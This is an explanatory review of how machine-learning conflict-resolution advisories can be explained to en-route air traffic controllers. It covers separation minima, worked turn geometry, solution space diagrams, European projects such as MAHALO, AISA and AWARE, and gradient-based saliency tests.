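# Explaining machine-learning advisories to air traffic controllers

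## The controller's task and the three things an advisory has to explain

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and prevent needless delay. Researchers have built machine-learning systems to help them. These systems learn how to choose actions from examples or from trial and error, instead of following rules written by a programmer. They can produce an advisory, a specific proposed action such as a new heading for one aircraft, which the controller may accept, alter or reject. The controller remains responsible for the result but often cannot see how the system arrived at its proposal. Research on explaining advisories addresses this problem. It draws on computer science and the study of how people work with machines, and researchers do not all mean the same thing by "explanation".

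### Keeping aircraft apart

En-route controllers manage aircraft as they climb, cruise and descend between airports. Each controller works a sector, a block of airspace with its own routes and procedures. Before a flight, the operator files a plan, as Gould, De Ath and colleagues explain in *AirTrafficGen* (2025), a paper on generating training exercises. The plan lists the fixes (named points on the map) along the route and the level at which the aircraft should leave the sector. Flight levels are in hundreds of feet, so flight level 250 is 25,000 feet. The controller watches the traffic on radar, instructs pilots by radio, and agrees with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary.

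The usual minimum separation en route is 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one aircraft may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. The horizontal minimum varies with place and equipment. In the United States, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the federal rules for controllers, requires 5 miles below flight level 600 and 10 miles at or above it, and permits 3 miles up to flight level 230 where radar coverage and local procedures meet certain conditions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) working paper *Application of ATC Separation Minimums* quotes a regional plan for Asia and the Pacific under which control units should keep separation as close to the international minima as their automation, communications, surveillance and staff competence permit.

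Good controllers do more than maintain the separation minimum. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe the basic course at NATS, the British air traffic control company, because they wanted to test computer agents by the same standard as trainees. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Under safety, trainees learn to arrange traffic so that the aircraft will stay at least the minimum apart even if the controller never speaks to them again. Radios can fail, so a plan that depends on giving a second instruction five minutes later is weak even if the aircraft end up well apart.

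A conflict is a predicted loss of the required minimum distance between two aircraft. The prediction is based on the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the two will reach if both keep to their present or proposed courses. In the basic types of conflict, the tracks cross, the aircraft meet head-on, or a faster one catches up with a slower one. Controllers start to think about a pair long before the two aircraft are close to 5 miles apart. No formal measure exists of when two aircraft become relevant to each other, so Gould and colleagues talked to controllers and decided to count a pair as relevant if their level ranges overlap and they will come within 20 nautical miles of each other, which amounts to two or three minutes of flight.

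To resolve a conflict, the controller changes an aircraft's level, heading or speed. In one example from Carvell and colleagues, an aircraft needs to climb through another's level, and the controller stops its climb 1,000 feet below. In another, the controller turns the other aircraft behind the climbing one, which can then climb freely. The controller has many options. Controllers usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees, as Kent, De Ath and colleagues note in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), so each aircraft has 72 possible headings. There are also about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet.

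British controllers already have computer help with the conflict-detection half of the job. The most advanced tools, iFACTS and iTEC, forecast each aircraft's path, help pick out pairs that may come too close, and let the controller try out an instruction before giving it. They do not suggest an instruction, as Carvell, De Ath and colleagues point out in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026). An advisory adds that suggestion. The advisories that Westin, Borst and colleagues tested in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* differed in which aircraft to turn, when, in which direction and by how much, and in the closest point of approach (CPA) that the turn aimed for.

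A controller has to check an advisory differently from a conflict alert. A conflict alert is a claim about the traffic, which the controller can compare with the radar picture. An advisory recommends one of many actions that would keep the aircraft apart, so a controller who has confirmed that the action would work may still have good reason to do something else.

### A conflict between two aircraft

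In a constructed example, two aircraft fly at the same level at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. Their tracks cross at 90 degrees, and each aircraft is 80 nautical miles from the crossing point. They are therefore 113.1 nautical miles apart (80 × √2) and will reach the crossing point together in ten minutes, with a CPA of zero.

Suppose that one of them turns at once by an angle θ and the other carries on. Seen from either cockpit before the turn, the other aircraft approaches straight along the line that joins them. Because the speeds are equal, a turn of θ swings that relative path by half of θ, and the path then misses by

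CPA = 113.1 × sin(θ/2).

| Turn | CPA | Meets the 5-mile minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 4.9 nm | No, just short |
| 6 degrees | 5.9 nm | Yes |
| 10 degrees | 9.9 nm | Yes, with almost 5 miles to spare |

The formula assumes equal and constant speeds, an instant turn, no wind, and no return to the original route. A real aircraft takes time to turn, and its pilot will want to return to the route, so the figures are useful for comparing advisories but a poor guide to flying one.

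Even this small case leaves room for disagreement. A turn of 6 degrees is enough in theory, but a controller who works in steps of 5 would have to choose between 5 degrees, which falls a tenth of a mile short of the minimum, and 10 degrees, which gives nearly twice the minimum. The direction of the turn does not affect the CPA. A 10-degree turn gives 9.9 miles whether it takes the aircraft behind the other or in front, though the closest approach comes after about 9.2 minutes in the first case and about 11 in the second. Delay makes a turn much less effective. After five minutes the distance between the aircraft has halved, and a 10-degree turn gives only 4.9 miles, the same as a 5-degree turn at the start.

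### Learning from solutions and learning from a score

In supervised learning, engineers collect many recorded traffic situations along with what a controller did in each, and adjust the model until its output matches the controller's action as often as possible. They then give it new situations. Westin and colleagues sorted controllers' turns into labels for this purpose, so that turning aircraft A 15 degrees to the right was labelled "aircraft A, 11-15 degrees", and their model had to find the label that best fitted an image of the conflict. Such a model imitates controllers without testing whether they were right. If most of the controllers in the recordings sent one aircraft behind the other with a 10-degree turn, the model will tend to propose the same for the pair above because that is what controllers do.

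Reinforcement learning needs no recorded solutions. The system practises in a simulator, where at each step it receives a description of the situation (the state), chooses an action and gets a numerical score (the reward). Over many runs it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Training usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) gives a simple example of a reward. A simulated aircraft crosses a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles with a no-fly zone in the middle, and at each step it can turn 5 degrees left or right or hold its heading. A step towards the target scores 0 and a step away from it scores −2. Touching the edge of the square scores −50, entering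 the zone scores −200, and leaving the square at exactly the right point scores 200.

The designers chose each of those numbers. The list has no penalty for turning, so a route full of small corrections can score as well as one with two clean turns. The difference is large for a controller, because every correction means another radio call. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues penalised frequent instructions when they trained their own system, because a controller would say "turn left 30 degrees" once rather than "turn left 10 degrees" three times. Each system maximises a reward its designers wrote, and is "optimal" only by that measure.

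### Transparency, explanation and strategic conformance

Transparency is the degree to which a system lets its user see what information it uses, how it works and what it aims to do. Explanation is a narrower concept, meaning information given to the user about why the system produced a particular output. A system can be fairly transparent without providing explanations, for instance by showing on the radar screen which headings would cause a conflict. Strategic conformance is the apparent match between how the system and the controller solve a problem. The match is called apparent because a model may propose the turn a controller would have made but arrive at it in a quite different way.

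Authors in the field define their terms differently. Westin and colleagues define transparency by how far a system makes its internal processes apparent. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes the same group's project, MAHALO, and defines transparency as how well the system can explain why it took a decision. "Explainability" and "interpretability" are used even more loosely. Mehmeti and colleagues define explainability as the degree to which people can understand a system's workings and decisions, and use "interpretability" for much the same thing. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, distinguish the two, calling the traffic display "interpretable" and a model whose inner workings have been exposed "explainable". Kent and colleagues call their agent interpretable because it follows written rules, so a person can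 trace every instruction back to the condition that triggered it. A good diagram beside an opaque neural network would count as interpretable in Cocchioni's usage but not in Kent's.

The right explanation also depends on its audience. Mehmeti and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes explanations for developers, for the people who use a system in operation, and for those who govern and maintain it afterwards. Controllers belong to the second group. They may have only ten minutes before two aircraft meet, so an explanation that satisfies an engineer with an afternoon to study it may be useless to them.

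### Three questions about one advisory

Suppose a system advises turning one of the two aircraft 10 degrees to pass behind the other. A controller could reasonably want to know three things about that advice.

An advisory has to show the controller what data and constraints the system used. The system presumably had both aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, and the 5-mile separation minimum. It may or may not have had the wind, a third aircraft 30 miles to the south, or the agreement that one of the pair would start its descent in four minutes. If it lacked the agreement, the predicted conflict may not exist, and the controller can reject the advisory without knowing anything about the model.

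*How did the inputs lead to the output?* The answer should identify which inputs most influenced the model and what change in them would have produced a different turn. This is easy for a system that follows written rules. It is harder for a neural network, which computes its output through a long series of calculations with learned numbers, none of which stands for a reason that a controller would recognise. Someone can always write a plausible explanation afterwards, such as "a 10-degree turn passes behind with 9.9 miles", but it may be true of the traffic even if the network responded mainly to something else in its input. Fidelity is how closely an explanation agrees with what the model computes.

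An advisory has to explain by whose standard it is best. The 10-degree turn might come from a personal model, which reproduces one controller's preferred solutions, or from a group model, trained on the pooled solutions of many controllers. An optimised model, which is built to get the best score on a stated objective, might well have proposed 6 degrees, since that meets the minimum separation with a smaller change of course. A controller who likes to keep 8 miles between aircraft would refuse the 6-degree turn even if the data and the calculation were correct. Kent and colleagues observe that controllers expect tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres, and that solutions from optimisation methods often look erratic or robotic to them. Westin and colleagues argue that what is optimal depends partly on the user's preferences. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that a system that goes against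 a controller's preference should be able to explain why its own solution is better.

An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. A display that marks every heading closed by the other aircraft will show that 10 degrees is safe, but it will also show that 15 degrees is safe, so it does not explain the choice between them. A faithful account of a network's inner workings does not show whether its reward gave any weight to what the controller cares about.

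### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these questions with several methods, which support different conclusions. Theory and display design can establish that information is available and correct, but not whether a busy controller will use it. For example, a designer can work out from the geometry which headings are open and draw them, and anyone can check the drawing. Computational tests measure fidelity, or how well an explanation matches the model it describes. A test might alter an input that the explanation ranks as important and record whether the advisory changes. These tests do not involve controllers. Modelling studies compare what personal, group and optimised models propose for the same conflicts, which gives some idea of how much controllers agree with one another and how consistent each one is from day to day.

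Only controlled experiments can show that an explanation changed what controllers did, because the researchers vary the advice or the explanation and keep the traffic the same. But the exercises are short and simplified. Westin and colleagues recruited a good number of professionals, 34 controllers, but had only three hours with each, so they could use only two traffic scenarios in the main experiment. Interviews and observation cover more of controllers' ordinary work and reveal needs that nobody thought to test, though what controllers ask for may not help them. Rules show what authorities require, and tools in operation show what controllers already have, but neither proves that the explanations help.

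## Theory and display design: showing the data and constraints behind an advisory

To help a controller understand an advisory, a designer can show how the system reached it or show the traffic problem the system had to solve. Theories of what an operator should see differ mainly in which they favour, and lead to different displays and different predictions about the controllers who use them.

### What an operator should see

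The best-known theory starts from situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The psychologist Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in 1995. *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a conflict. A controller notices that two aircraft are at the same altitude (perception), realises that their routes cross (interpretation), and works out when and where they will lose separation (projection).

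In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory applied the same three levels to what a machine should show its operator. The first level shows what the system is doing and what it aims to achieve. The second adds its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account, and the third adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. For the two aircraft that will meet in ten minutes, a first-level display would give the 10-degree turn and the 5-mile minimum. A second-level display might add that a turn in the other direction would bring the aircraft too close to a third one. A third-level display would also show that the pair will pass 9.9 miles apart in about nine minutes and how much a change in wind could reduce that distance. Chen's theory predicts that a controller with all three levels will accept more of the good advisories and reject more of the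 bad ones. If controllers instead accepted more of both, that would count against the theory.

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed a wider list in 2013. The operator should know the machine's purpose, its current task, how it analyses a situation, and what information it has about its surroundings. Lyons also wanted the operator to see how the two divide the work and what the machine has inferred about the operator. On this theory, a controller who knows that the designers wanted to save distance will attribute a very tight turn to that aim rather than to a mistake. The last two items matter for systems that infer a controller's intentions. *AWARE*, from Johannes Kepler University Linz, describes a European project that plans to do this by tracking attention and use of the controls. If the system infers the wrong intention, its help will look arbitrary unless the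 controller can see what it inferred.

Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, displays the constraints of the problem rather than the workings of the algorithm. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes the air traffic control version as a picture of go and no-go regions. Some of the boundaries come from physical constraints, such as an aircraft's speed range, and the rest come from procedural ones, such as the separation minimum. In theory, a controller can use the display to check an advisory, or find a better one, without knowing anything about the algorithm, so it should not matter whether the advice came from a neural network, a set of rules or a colleague.

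This approach should be good at exposing faults in the algorithm, because a faulty advisory will often fall in a no-go region. It is much worse at exposing faults in the data, because the display and the algorithm usually use the same data. If that data is missing an agreed descent, for example, the display will show a conflict that will never happen, and the advisory will appear to solve it. A second-level explanation in Chen's sense might expose data faults better, provided it listed the planned levels the system had used and the controller had time to read them.

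### Crossing conformance with transparency

The European MAHALO project used both approaches. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* (Bonelli, Borst and colleagues) describes three displays for the same advisory. The baseline shows only a line for the proposed heading. "Domain transparency" adds polygons that mark the no-go areas around nearby aircraft, as in ecological interface design. "Agent transparency" adds a text message with the reason for the solution, which is closer to what Chen and Lyons had in mind. *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a message that one solution keeps the aircraft closer to its route than another.

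The researchers then crossed transparency with strategic conformance in a table. Each cell has a nickname and the reaction they expected from controllers.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **Low conformance** | "Stupid AI": the advice is strange and the controller cannot see why | "Peculiar AI": the advice is strange but the controller can see why |
| **High conformance** | "Confusing AI": the advice is right but the controller cannot see why | "Perfect AI": the advice is right and the controller can see why |

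Bonelli and colleagues present the table as a hypothesis. It rests on some doubtful assumptions, most obviously that advice is "right" when it matches the controller's habits. Under that assumption, a safe turn that saves several miles would count as strange if the controller would not have chosen it. Nunes and colleagues concede that a system that copies a controller perfectly may copy poor decisions too.

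The "Confusing AI" cell is also oddly named. A controller who receives the turn he or she was about to give will probably assume that the system had the same reason. That assumption may be false, so misplaced confidence seems a more likely problem in that cell than confusion.

The table also has only one column for high transparency, although the project built two kinds. No-go polygons can show that a strange turn is safe without making it seem less strange. Whether a controller who sees only the polygons "can see why" depends on what the polygons contain.

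### How the solution space diagram works

The solution space diagram is the main display of this kind for headings and speeds. Each diagram is drawn for one aircraft, A, and shows which velocities would bring A into conflict with another aircraft, B. Drawing it takes three steps.

The first step considers A's velocity relative to B, meaning A's motion as it would look from B. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles around B, and from A draw the two straight lines that just touch it. The lines form a cone, and if A's relative velocity points into the cone, A will pass within 5 miles of B. Each side of the cone makes an angle of

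arcsin(5/d)

with the line from A to B, where d is the present distance in nautical miles. The same result follows from the usual calculation of the closest point of approach, which Zou and colleagues set out. If the relative velocity makes an angle φ with the line between the aircraft, they will pass d × sin φ miles apart, which is less than 5 when sin φ is less than 5/d.

A controller cannot instruct an aircraft to fly a relative velocity, so the second step adds B's own velocity to every velocity in the cone. This shifts the whole cone so that its tip sits at the end of B's velocity arrow. Any velocity for A that falls inside the shifted cone leads to a conflict.

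In the third step, two circles centred on A mark its minimum and maximum speed, and the diagram keeps only the ring between them. Every point in the ring is a velocity that A could fly. The point's direction from the centre gives the heading, and its distance gives the speed. The cone covers part of the ring and rules out the headings and speeds there. Each additional aircraft adds another cone. Designers usually also draw A's current velocity and the direction to the point where it should leave the sector.

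In the constructed example, the aircraft are 113.1 miles apart, so each side of the cone lies 2.5 degrees from the line between them. A turn rotates the relative velocity by half the angle of the turn, so A has to turn about 5.1 degrees to move the relative velocity out of the cone. The closed range grows quickly if the controller waits.

| Time waited | Distance between aircraft | Half-angle of the cone | Headings closed on each side of the present one |
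|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 113.1 nm | 2.5 degrees | 5.1 degrees |
| 5 minutes | 56.6 nm | 5.1 degrees | 10.1 degrees |
| 8 minutes | 22.6 nm | 12.8 degrees | 25.5 degrees |

The diagram also shows which speed changes would resolve the conflict. If A keeps its heading and the controller acts at once, A must slow from 480 to about 439 knots or accelerate to about 524. Both velocities lie outside the cone, but for an aircraft already near its maximum speed, the faster one also lies outside the ring and is therefore unavailable. These figures also assume instant manoeuvres and no wind.

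When a display shows the data and constraints behind an advisory, a controller can check everything on it against the radar, but it shows only the aircraft and limits that someone chose to include.

### What the system leaves out before it gives advice

A tool from the AWARE project is a good case for examining these decisions because *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) lists most of its settings. The tool finds conflicts and proposes solutions for an AI assistant, though it follows written rules and does not itself use machine learning.

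AWARE's tool begins by comparing every aircraft with every other, or 45 pairs for ten aircraft. It calculates full details only for pairs that will pass within 10 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. In the British training exercises, pairs counted as relevant out to 20 miles, so AWARE's tool would leave out some pairs that those exercises included, such as two aircraft that will pass 12 miles apart. The tool still checks each proposed manoeuvre against the rest of the traffic in the sector, so an aircraft that was irrelevant to the original conflict can rule out a solution. If the display hides that aircraft, the controller sees a left turn where a right turn would have been shorter and can't tell that the right turn was unsafe. It is more dangerous if the display doesn't show what the tool has left unchecked. Controllers told the AWARE team that existing detection tools typically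 ignore conflicts that would arise in the next sector, and a controller who doesn't know this may take an empty screen as proof that the way is clear.

The tool searches 15 minutes ahead for conflicts and starts to propose solutions ten minutes before the closest point of approach. Pérez-Castán and colleagues explain that a longer search would depend on path predictions that may not be accurate enough, and would produce more false and missed alerts. A proposed solution may create a new conflict more than ten minutes later and still count as valid, though the tool ranks it below one that does not. The controller needs to know about that limit, because "free of conflict for ten minutes" is a much weaker assurance than the lasting separation that British trainees learn to arrange. Before offering a solution, the tool tests the manoeuvre as if the pilot started it at once, after 15 seconds and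 after 30 seconds, and the proposal expires after 30 seconds. A controller who cannot see the expiry time might issue an expired solution that may no longer be safe.

The permitted manoeuvres are perhaps the easiest limit to overlook. AWARE's tool can send an aircraft direct to a later point on its route, move it to its planned cruising or exit level, change its level by 1,000 or 2,000 feet, or hold or stop a climb or descent. It cannot propose a heading or a change of speed, so it could not have suggested the 10-degree turn in the example. When none of its manoeuvres works, it warns the controller that it has found no solution, and the controller has to look for one among the headings that the tool never tried. Without a list of the permitted manoeuvres, a controller cannot tell whether the tool rejected an option or never tested it.

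The last constraints to consider are the limits of the sector and the aircraft. Controllers interviewed by Pérez-Castán and colleagues said that neighbouring sectors may require 3, 5, 8, 10 or 20 miles of separation, and informal local arrangements affect how they hand over traffic. An advisory that meets the 5-mile minimum may therefore leave two aircraft too close together for a neighbouring sector that requires 10. The tool also sometimes uses crude substitutes for data on an aircraft's performance. It has no data on where an aircraft will begin its descent, so it allows a climb to cruising level only in the first 75 per cent of the route. On a 2,000-mile flight, this rule forbids the climb for the last 500 miles, although a descent from cruising level usually takes little more than 100. If the display showed why the climb was excluded, the controller could overrule the tool. Otherwise,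 the controller might assume that the aircraft was too heavy or that there was traffic above.

### The same picture for the controller and the model

If the controller and the machine-learning model worked from the same picture, the controller would at least know what information the model had. In 2021, Nunes and colleagues tried to arrange this for the MAHALO project by giving the solution space diagram to controllers as a display and to two neural networks as an image.

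One network used supervised learning to reproduce controllers' solutions. It received the top half of the diagram, 128 by 64 pixels, with the aircraft's current heading pointing up, and chose among three heading changes. The other network used reinforcement learning and chose among six. It learned first from a conventional algorithm's solutions, which saved time in the simulator, and then from practice. A planned hybrid would balance what the controller would do with what scored best.

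Showing the controller the same picture as the networks explains less of the advice than it seems to. The networks received a processed version without the lower half. The reinforcement-learning network's version also had a single channel, so the colours a controller sees could reach it only as shades, if at all. Each network could choose from only a few answers, while the diagram shows every open heading. A controller who sees that a 6-degree turn is open but is advised to turn 10 degrees might look for a reason in the traffic, when the network had no 6-degree option. The picture also does not show which pixels influenced the answer, and establishing that requires computational tests of fidelity.

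Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram leaves out altitude, although they call altitude instructions the most common way to resolve conflicts en route. They also note that it shows which heading avoids the conflict but not when the aircraft can turn back towards its route. Penalising long routes during training would encourage the network to find solutions with an easy return, but the controller would still not see the return in the diagram. The researchers suggested a newer display, the travel space representation, which marks safe places for an intermediate point and so covers both parts of the detour.

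Nunes and colleagues describe the networks and plan three experiments, first with students and then with professional controllers in Italy and Sweden. They report that early tests of the networks were promising but give no accuracy figures, and they had no results from controllers yet. Their paper therefore supports the claim that a network can take a readable diagram as its input, but it was still a hypothesis that this makes the network's advice easier to understand.

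### A planner that searches the solution space

Zou and colleagues (2026) went further and dropped the neural network. Their planner applies the constraints explicitly, one after another, and then searches the remaining points. It first draws an ellipse from the aircraft's present position around the points that the aircraft could visit without arriving more than 300 seconds late. It removes points less than 10 miles away, since an aircraft needs room between turns, and points that would need a turn of more than 60 degrees. Finally, it removes points that the aircraft could reach only by crossing closed airspace or coming within 5 miles of another aircraft. From the remaining points, it picks the one with the lowest total of time already flown and estimated time to go, and repeats the process from there until it reaches the exit. This search method is called A* (pronounced "A star").

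The test interface lets a controller inspect each stage. It shows the ellipse in green, the conflict areas in red and the search as a tree of yellow lines. Pointing at a red area brings up the aircraft causing it. Together, these features give an unusually complete view of the data and constraints the system used.

Simulations of the Delta sector above the Netherlands tested the planner with between 2 and 20 aircraft at the same level, using 100 random situations for each number. With points 5 miles apart and up to five turning points per route, the most accurate version found a conflict-free route for 99.7 per cent of aircraft on average. The version that is easiest to display, which draws conflict zones on the map, succeeded for 98.5 per cent and took about 4 milliseconds per route. A third version, which divides the airspace into cells and records when each is occupied, succeeded for only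 91.6 per cent, and for about 80 per cent when there were 20 aircraft.

The cell-based version's weaker result also matters for explanation. This version was the most cautious of the three because it treats a whole cell as occupied even when an aircraft's protected area covers only part of it. A display based on those cells would mark some safe routes as closed, and a controller who trusted the red areas would not look for a route through them.

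The order in which the planner routes aircraft is a less visible constraint. It plans one aircraft at a time and treats the routes it has already planned as fixed. Suppose aircraft A gets a long detour because aircraft B is in the way. The display correctly shows B as the obstacle, but if the planner had started with A, B could perhaps have moved by a mile or two instead. The fastest version of the planner can also miss a route that exists, so a failed search does not prove that there is no route.

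Zou and colleagues assumed constant speeds and a single flight level, and left out wind, uncertainty and the time an aircraft takes to turn. They ran no study with controllers and say they did not evaluate whether people find the planner easier to understand. The argument that the planner is interpretable therefore rests on its design and on earlier research on similar displays.

### Knowledge that a system can state: AISA and AWARE

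Diagrams show geometry well but cannot easily show a fact such as "this flight must cross the boundary at flight level 340". AISA, a European project that ended in 2022, put such facts in a knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the relations between them. One entry might link a flight to its callsign, and another might link it to the level the controller has assigned. The system then applies written rules to the entries to draw conclusions. For instance, if a flight's assigned level is 350 and its actual level has passed 350, the system concludes that the aircraft has overshot. Because the facts and the rule are in words and numbers, the system can give them as the reason for its conclusion.

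In *Creating an ATC knowledge graph in support of the artificial situational awareness*, Schrefl, Neumayr and colleagues (2022) built a knowledge graph from standard formats that aviation authorities already use to exchange data about airspace and flights. They interviewed controllers and watched them work to find out what was missing. The graph lacked control procedures, letters of agreement between units, aircraft performance and sector capacity, among other things. These are some of the things a controller would most want to check when an advisory looks wrong. The team added some of this knowledge and left letters of agreement, weather and further performance data for later work.

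Separate machine-learning modules predicted aircraft paths, detected conflicts and estimated traffic complexity, tasks that written rules handle poorly. The graph stored their results alongside the other facts. It also stored information about each module's training data and accuracy, which a rule could use to warn that a prediction was unreliable.

Samardžić and colleagues compared the system with Swiss controllers in a simulator, counting lapses in five monitoring tasks across 20 exercises chosen at random from 80. The system made no errors in four of the tasks, which covered 1,418 events such as an aircraft leaving its assigned level or approaching the sector boundary. In the fifth, conflict detection, the system misjudged 10 of 78 conflicts, and the controllers had lapses in 16.

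The comparison is less favourable to the machine than those totals suggest. Controllers were recorded as having a lapse in conflict detection when a short-term alert went off two minutes before the predicted loss of separation, whereas the system was recorded as having one when it predicted a larger distance than the true one. A controller who already had a plan might let the alert sound. The controllers also worked without some of their usual safety tools and without the colleague who usually plans ahead for the sector.

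All ten of the system's errors came from the machine-learning module. The rules worked correctly on wrong predictions, so the explanations would have been clear and traceable to their source but wrong, because they were based on false distances. In CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, the project's coordinator, Tomislav Radišić, says that the graph can reveal when an automated tool has reported a conflict that does not exist. That is plausible if the graph contains independent evidence, such as a planned change of level, but less so if its information about conflicts comes from the same machine-learning module. Radišić also says that there were no lapses in situational awareness, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for conflict detection. CORDIS notes in its summary of the project that the detection module needed further research.

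Speed was another limit. On a laptop, the graph took a median of 11.7 seconds to process one snapshot of the traffic, and 24.3 seconds at worst. An aircraft at 480 knots flies more than 3 miles in 24.3 seconds. Schrefl and colleagues thought better hardware might make real-time use possible.

AISA monitored traffic but did not propose solutions. Its successor, AWARE, added the tool with the limited list of manoeuvres. In one test, using Swiss traffic from July 2025 with altered entry times, an aircraft was descending through the level of another and would pass 1.5 miles from it in two minutes. The tool tried nine manoeuvres and rejected seven, naming the aircraft that blocked each one. The remaining two sent the level aircraft directly to later points on its route. The tool chose the nearer point because that skipped less of the route, and its advice included the need to coordinate with the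 next sector. The calculation took one or two seconds. In November 2025 the team showed the tool to controllers in Malmö and then interviewed nine of them. Pérez-Castán and colleagues report no measurements of how well the controllers understood or used its advice.

### Feasible advisories and chosen advisories

A display of constraints shows that an advisory is feasible but does not appear to show why the system chose it over other feasible ones. In the constructed example, a controller who works in steps of 5 degrees and turns an aircraft by no more than 60 degrees either way has 25 headings to choose from. The diagram rules out the present heading and the headings 5 degrees to either side of it, leaving 22 feasible headings.

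The choice among open headings depends on what the system is trying to achieve. Zou and colleagues let their planner balance delay against separation with the formula

cost = w × (delay / maximum delay) + (1 − w) × (minimum separation / actual separation),

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the importance of delay. Suppose that aircraft A turns to pass behind B, flies 80 miles and then turns back to rejoin its route at the same angle. With a maximum delay of 300 seconds, the formula gives these costs for two possible turns.

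| | 6-degree turn | 10-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance from B | 5.9 nm | 9.9 nm |
| Delay | 6.6 seconds | 18.2 seconds |
| Cost if only delay counts (w = 1) | 0.022 | 0.061 |
| Cost if both count equally (w = 0.5) | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The system chooses the option with the lower cost, so it advises 6 degrees in the first case and 10 in the second. The advice changes when w is about 0.9, although the traffic and the solution space diagram are the same on both sides of that value.

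The argument is weaker in heavy traffic. When cones from several aircraft cover most of the ring, only one or two headings may remain, and the constraints nearly explain the choice. In AWARE's example, the constraints cut nine manoeuvres to two. The missing explanation therefore matters most in light traffic, where many solutions are good and the controller has time to wonder about the one on the screen.

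A good diagram also shows some of the quantities that could have determined the advisory. The controller can see how far a heading lies from the edge of the cone, which indicates the margin of separation, and how far it lies from the direction of the exit, which indicates the detour. If the system always takes the shortest safe route, the heading it advises will lie at the edge of a closed region, on the side nearest the exit, and a controller who knows this objective can see from the diagram why the system chose that heading. When the objective is simple and written down, a constraint display and one sentence stating the objective may be enough. A network that learned from a reward is harder to explain this way, because its behaviour may not follow the reward closely in every situation.

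Supporters of ecological interface design could answer that the controller does not need the system's reason, because the display shows the open headings and a controller who dislikes the advised one can choose another. This is a fair reply if safety is the only concern. It is weaker when the system has found something better than the controller's usual choice, because the controller will reject the improvement without learning what it was.

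AWARE's explanations have the same gap, even though its rules are all written down. The researchers list ten questions that the tool's output should answer, including which aircraft should manoeuvre, whether the solution is free of conflict, how long it remains valid and why a rejected option failed. The list doesn't include why the winning option beat another valid one, although the tool ranks valid options by rules for safety, efficiency, change of level, distance from the conflict and change of route. In the Malmö trial, the window beside the aircraft showed only the winning manoeuvre, which the controller could accept or cancel. The tool could easily have shown its ranking as well.

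*Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control* (Westin, Hilburn and colleagues, 2020), which outlined the MAHALO project, proposed a fuller explanation. A system that models a controller's preferences could explain why its solution differs from the one the controller would have chosen, and why it rates its own higher. For the pair of aircraft, it might display that the controller usually turns 10 degrees, and that 6 degrees would save about 12 seconds and leave 5.9 miles. The controller could then decide whether 12 seconds were worth 4 miles of margin. To produce that message, the system needs a reliable model of what this controller would have done, which it cannot get from the geometry of the traffic.

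## Computational tests: tracing how the model's inputs lead to its advice

A diagram of open and closed headings does not show what produced the advice beside it. To find out which parts of the traffic a neural network responded to, researchers have to examine the network itself. They can change its inputs and record how the output changes, read some of the numbers it calculates between input and output, or train a simpler model to copy it. These tests need only a computer and a simulator, so researchers can repeat them thousands of times.

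### Gradients and heat maps

The simplest test measures the gradient, which is how much the output would change if one input changed very slightly. The software that trains neural networks already calculates it. For an image, a researcher can make a heat map by calculating the gradient for every pixel and colouring the pixels with the largest values. Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022) note in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning for aircraft separation assurance* that earlier researchers drew such maps over Atari game screens to find what a game-playing network responded to.

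A researcher could draw the same kind of map for the MAHALO network that received a solution space diagram as an image of 128 by 64 pixels. The map would have 8,192 values, and bright pixels along the edge of one aircraft's cone would suggest that the aircraft influenced the advice. But when an aircraft moves, its whole cone moves. The map would measure the effect of changing one pixel at a time, which produces images the network would never receive in use.

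Mehmeti and colleagues calculated gradients for a short list of numbers instead of an image. Their policy, which steers an aircraft across the 40-mile square and around the no-fly zone, is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each possible action (its Q-value) and takes the action with the highest estimate. It receives six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. Two layers of 128 artificial neurons turn these into three Q-values, for turning left, turning right and going straight on. At each step the researchers calculated

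saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s,

where Q_max is the highest of the three Q-values and s is the list of inputs. They drew the size of each gradient as a bar.

Mehmeti and colleagues present one flight of about 315 steps. In the first 140 steps, the bars for the zone and the target are both prominent. The bars for the zone's coordinates peak between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passes the zone, and the distance from the target dominates after that. They conclude that the network's priority shifts from safety to reaching its goal. The explanation does not affect performance, because calculating a gradient leaves the policy unchanged. But they do not report a success rate over many flights or any measure of fidelity, and there are reasons to doubt their reading of the bars.

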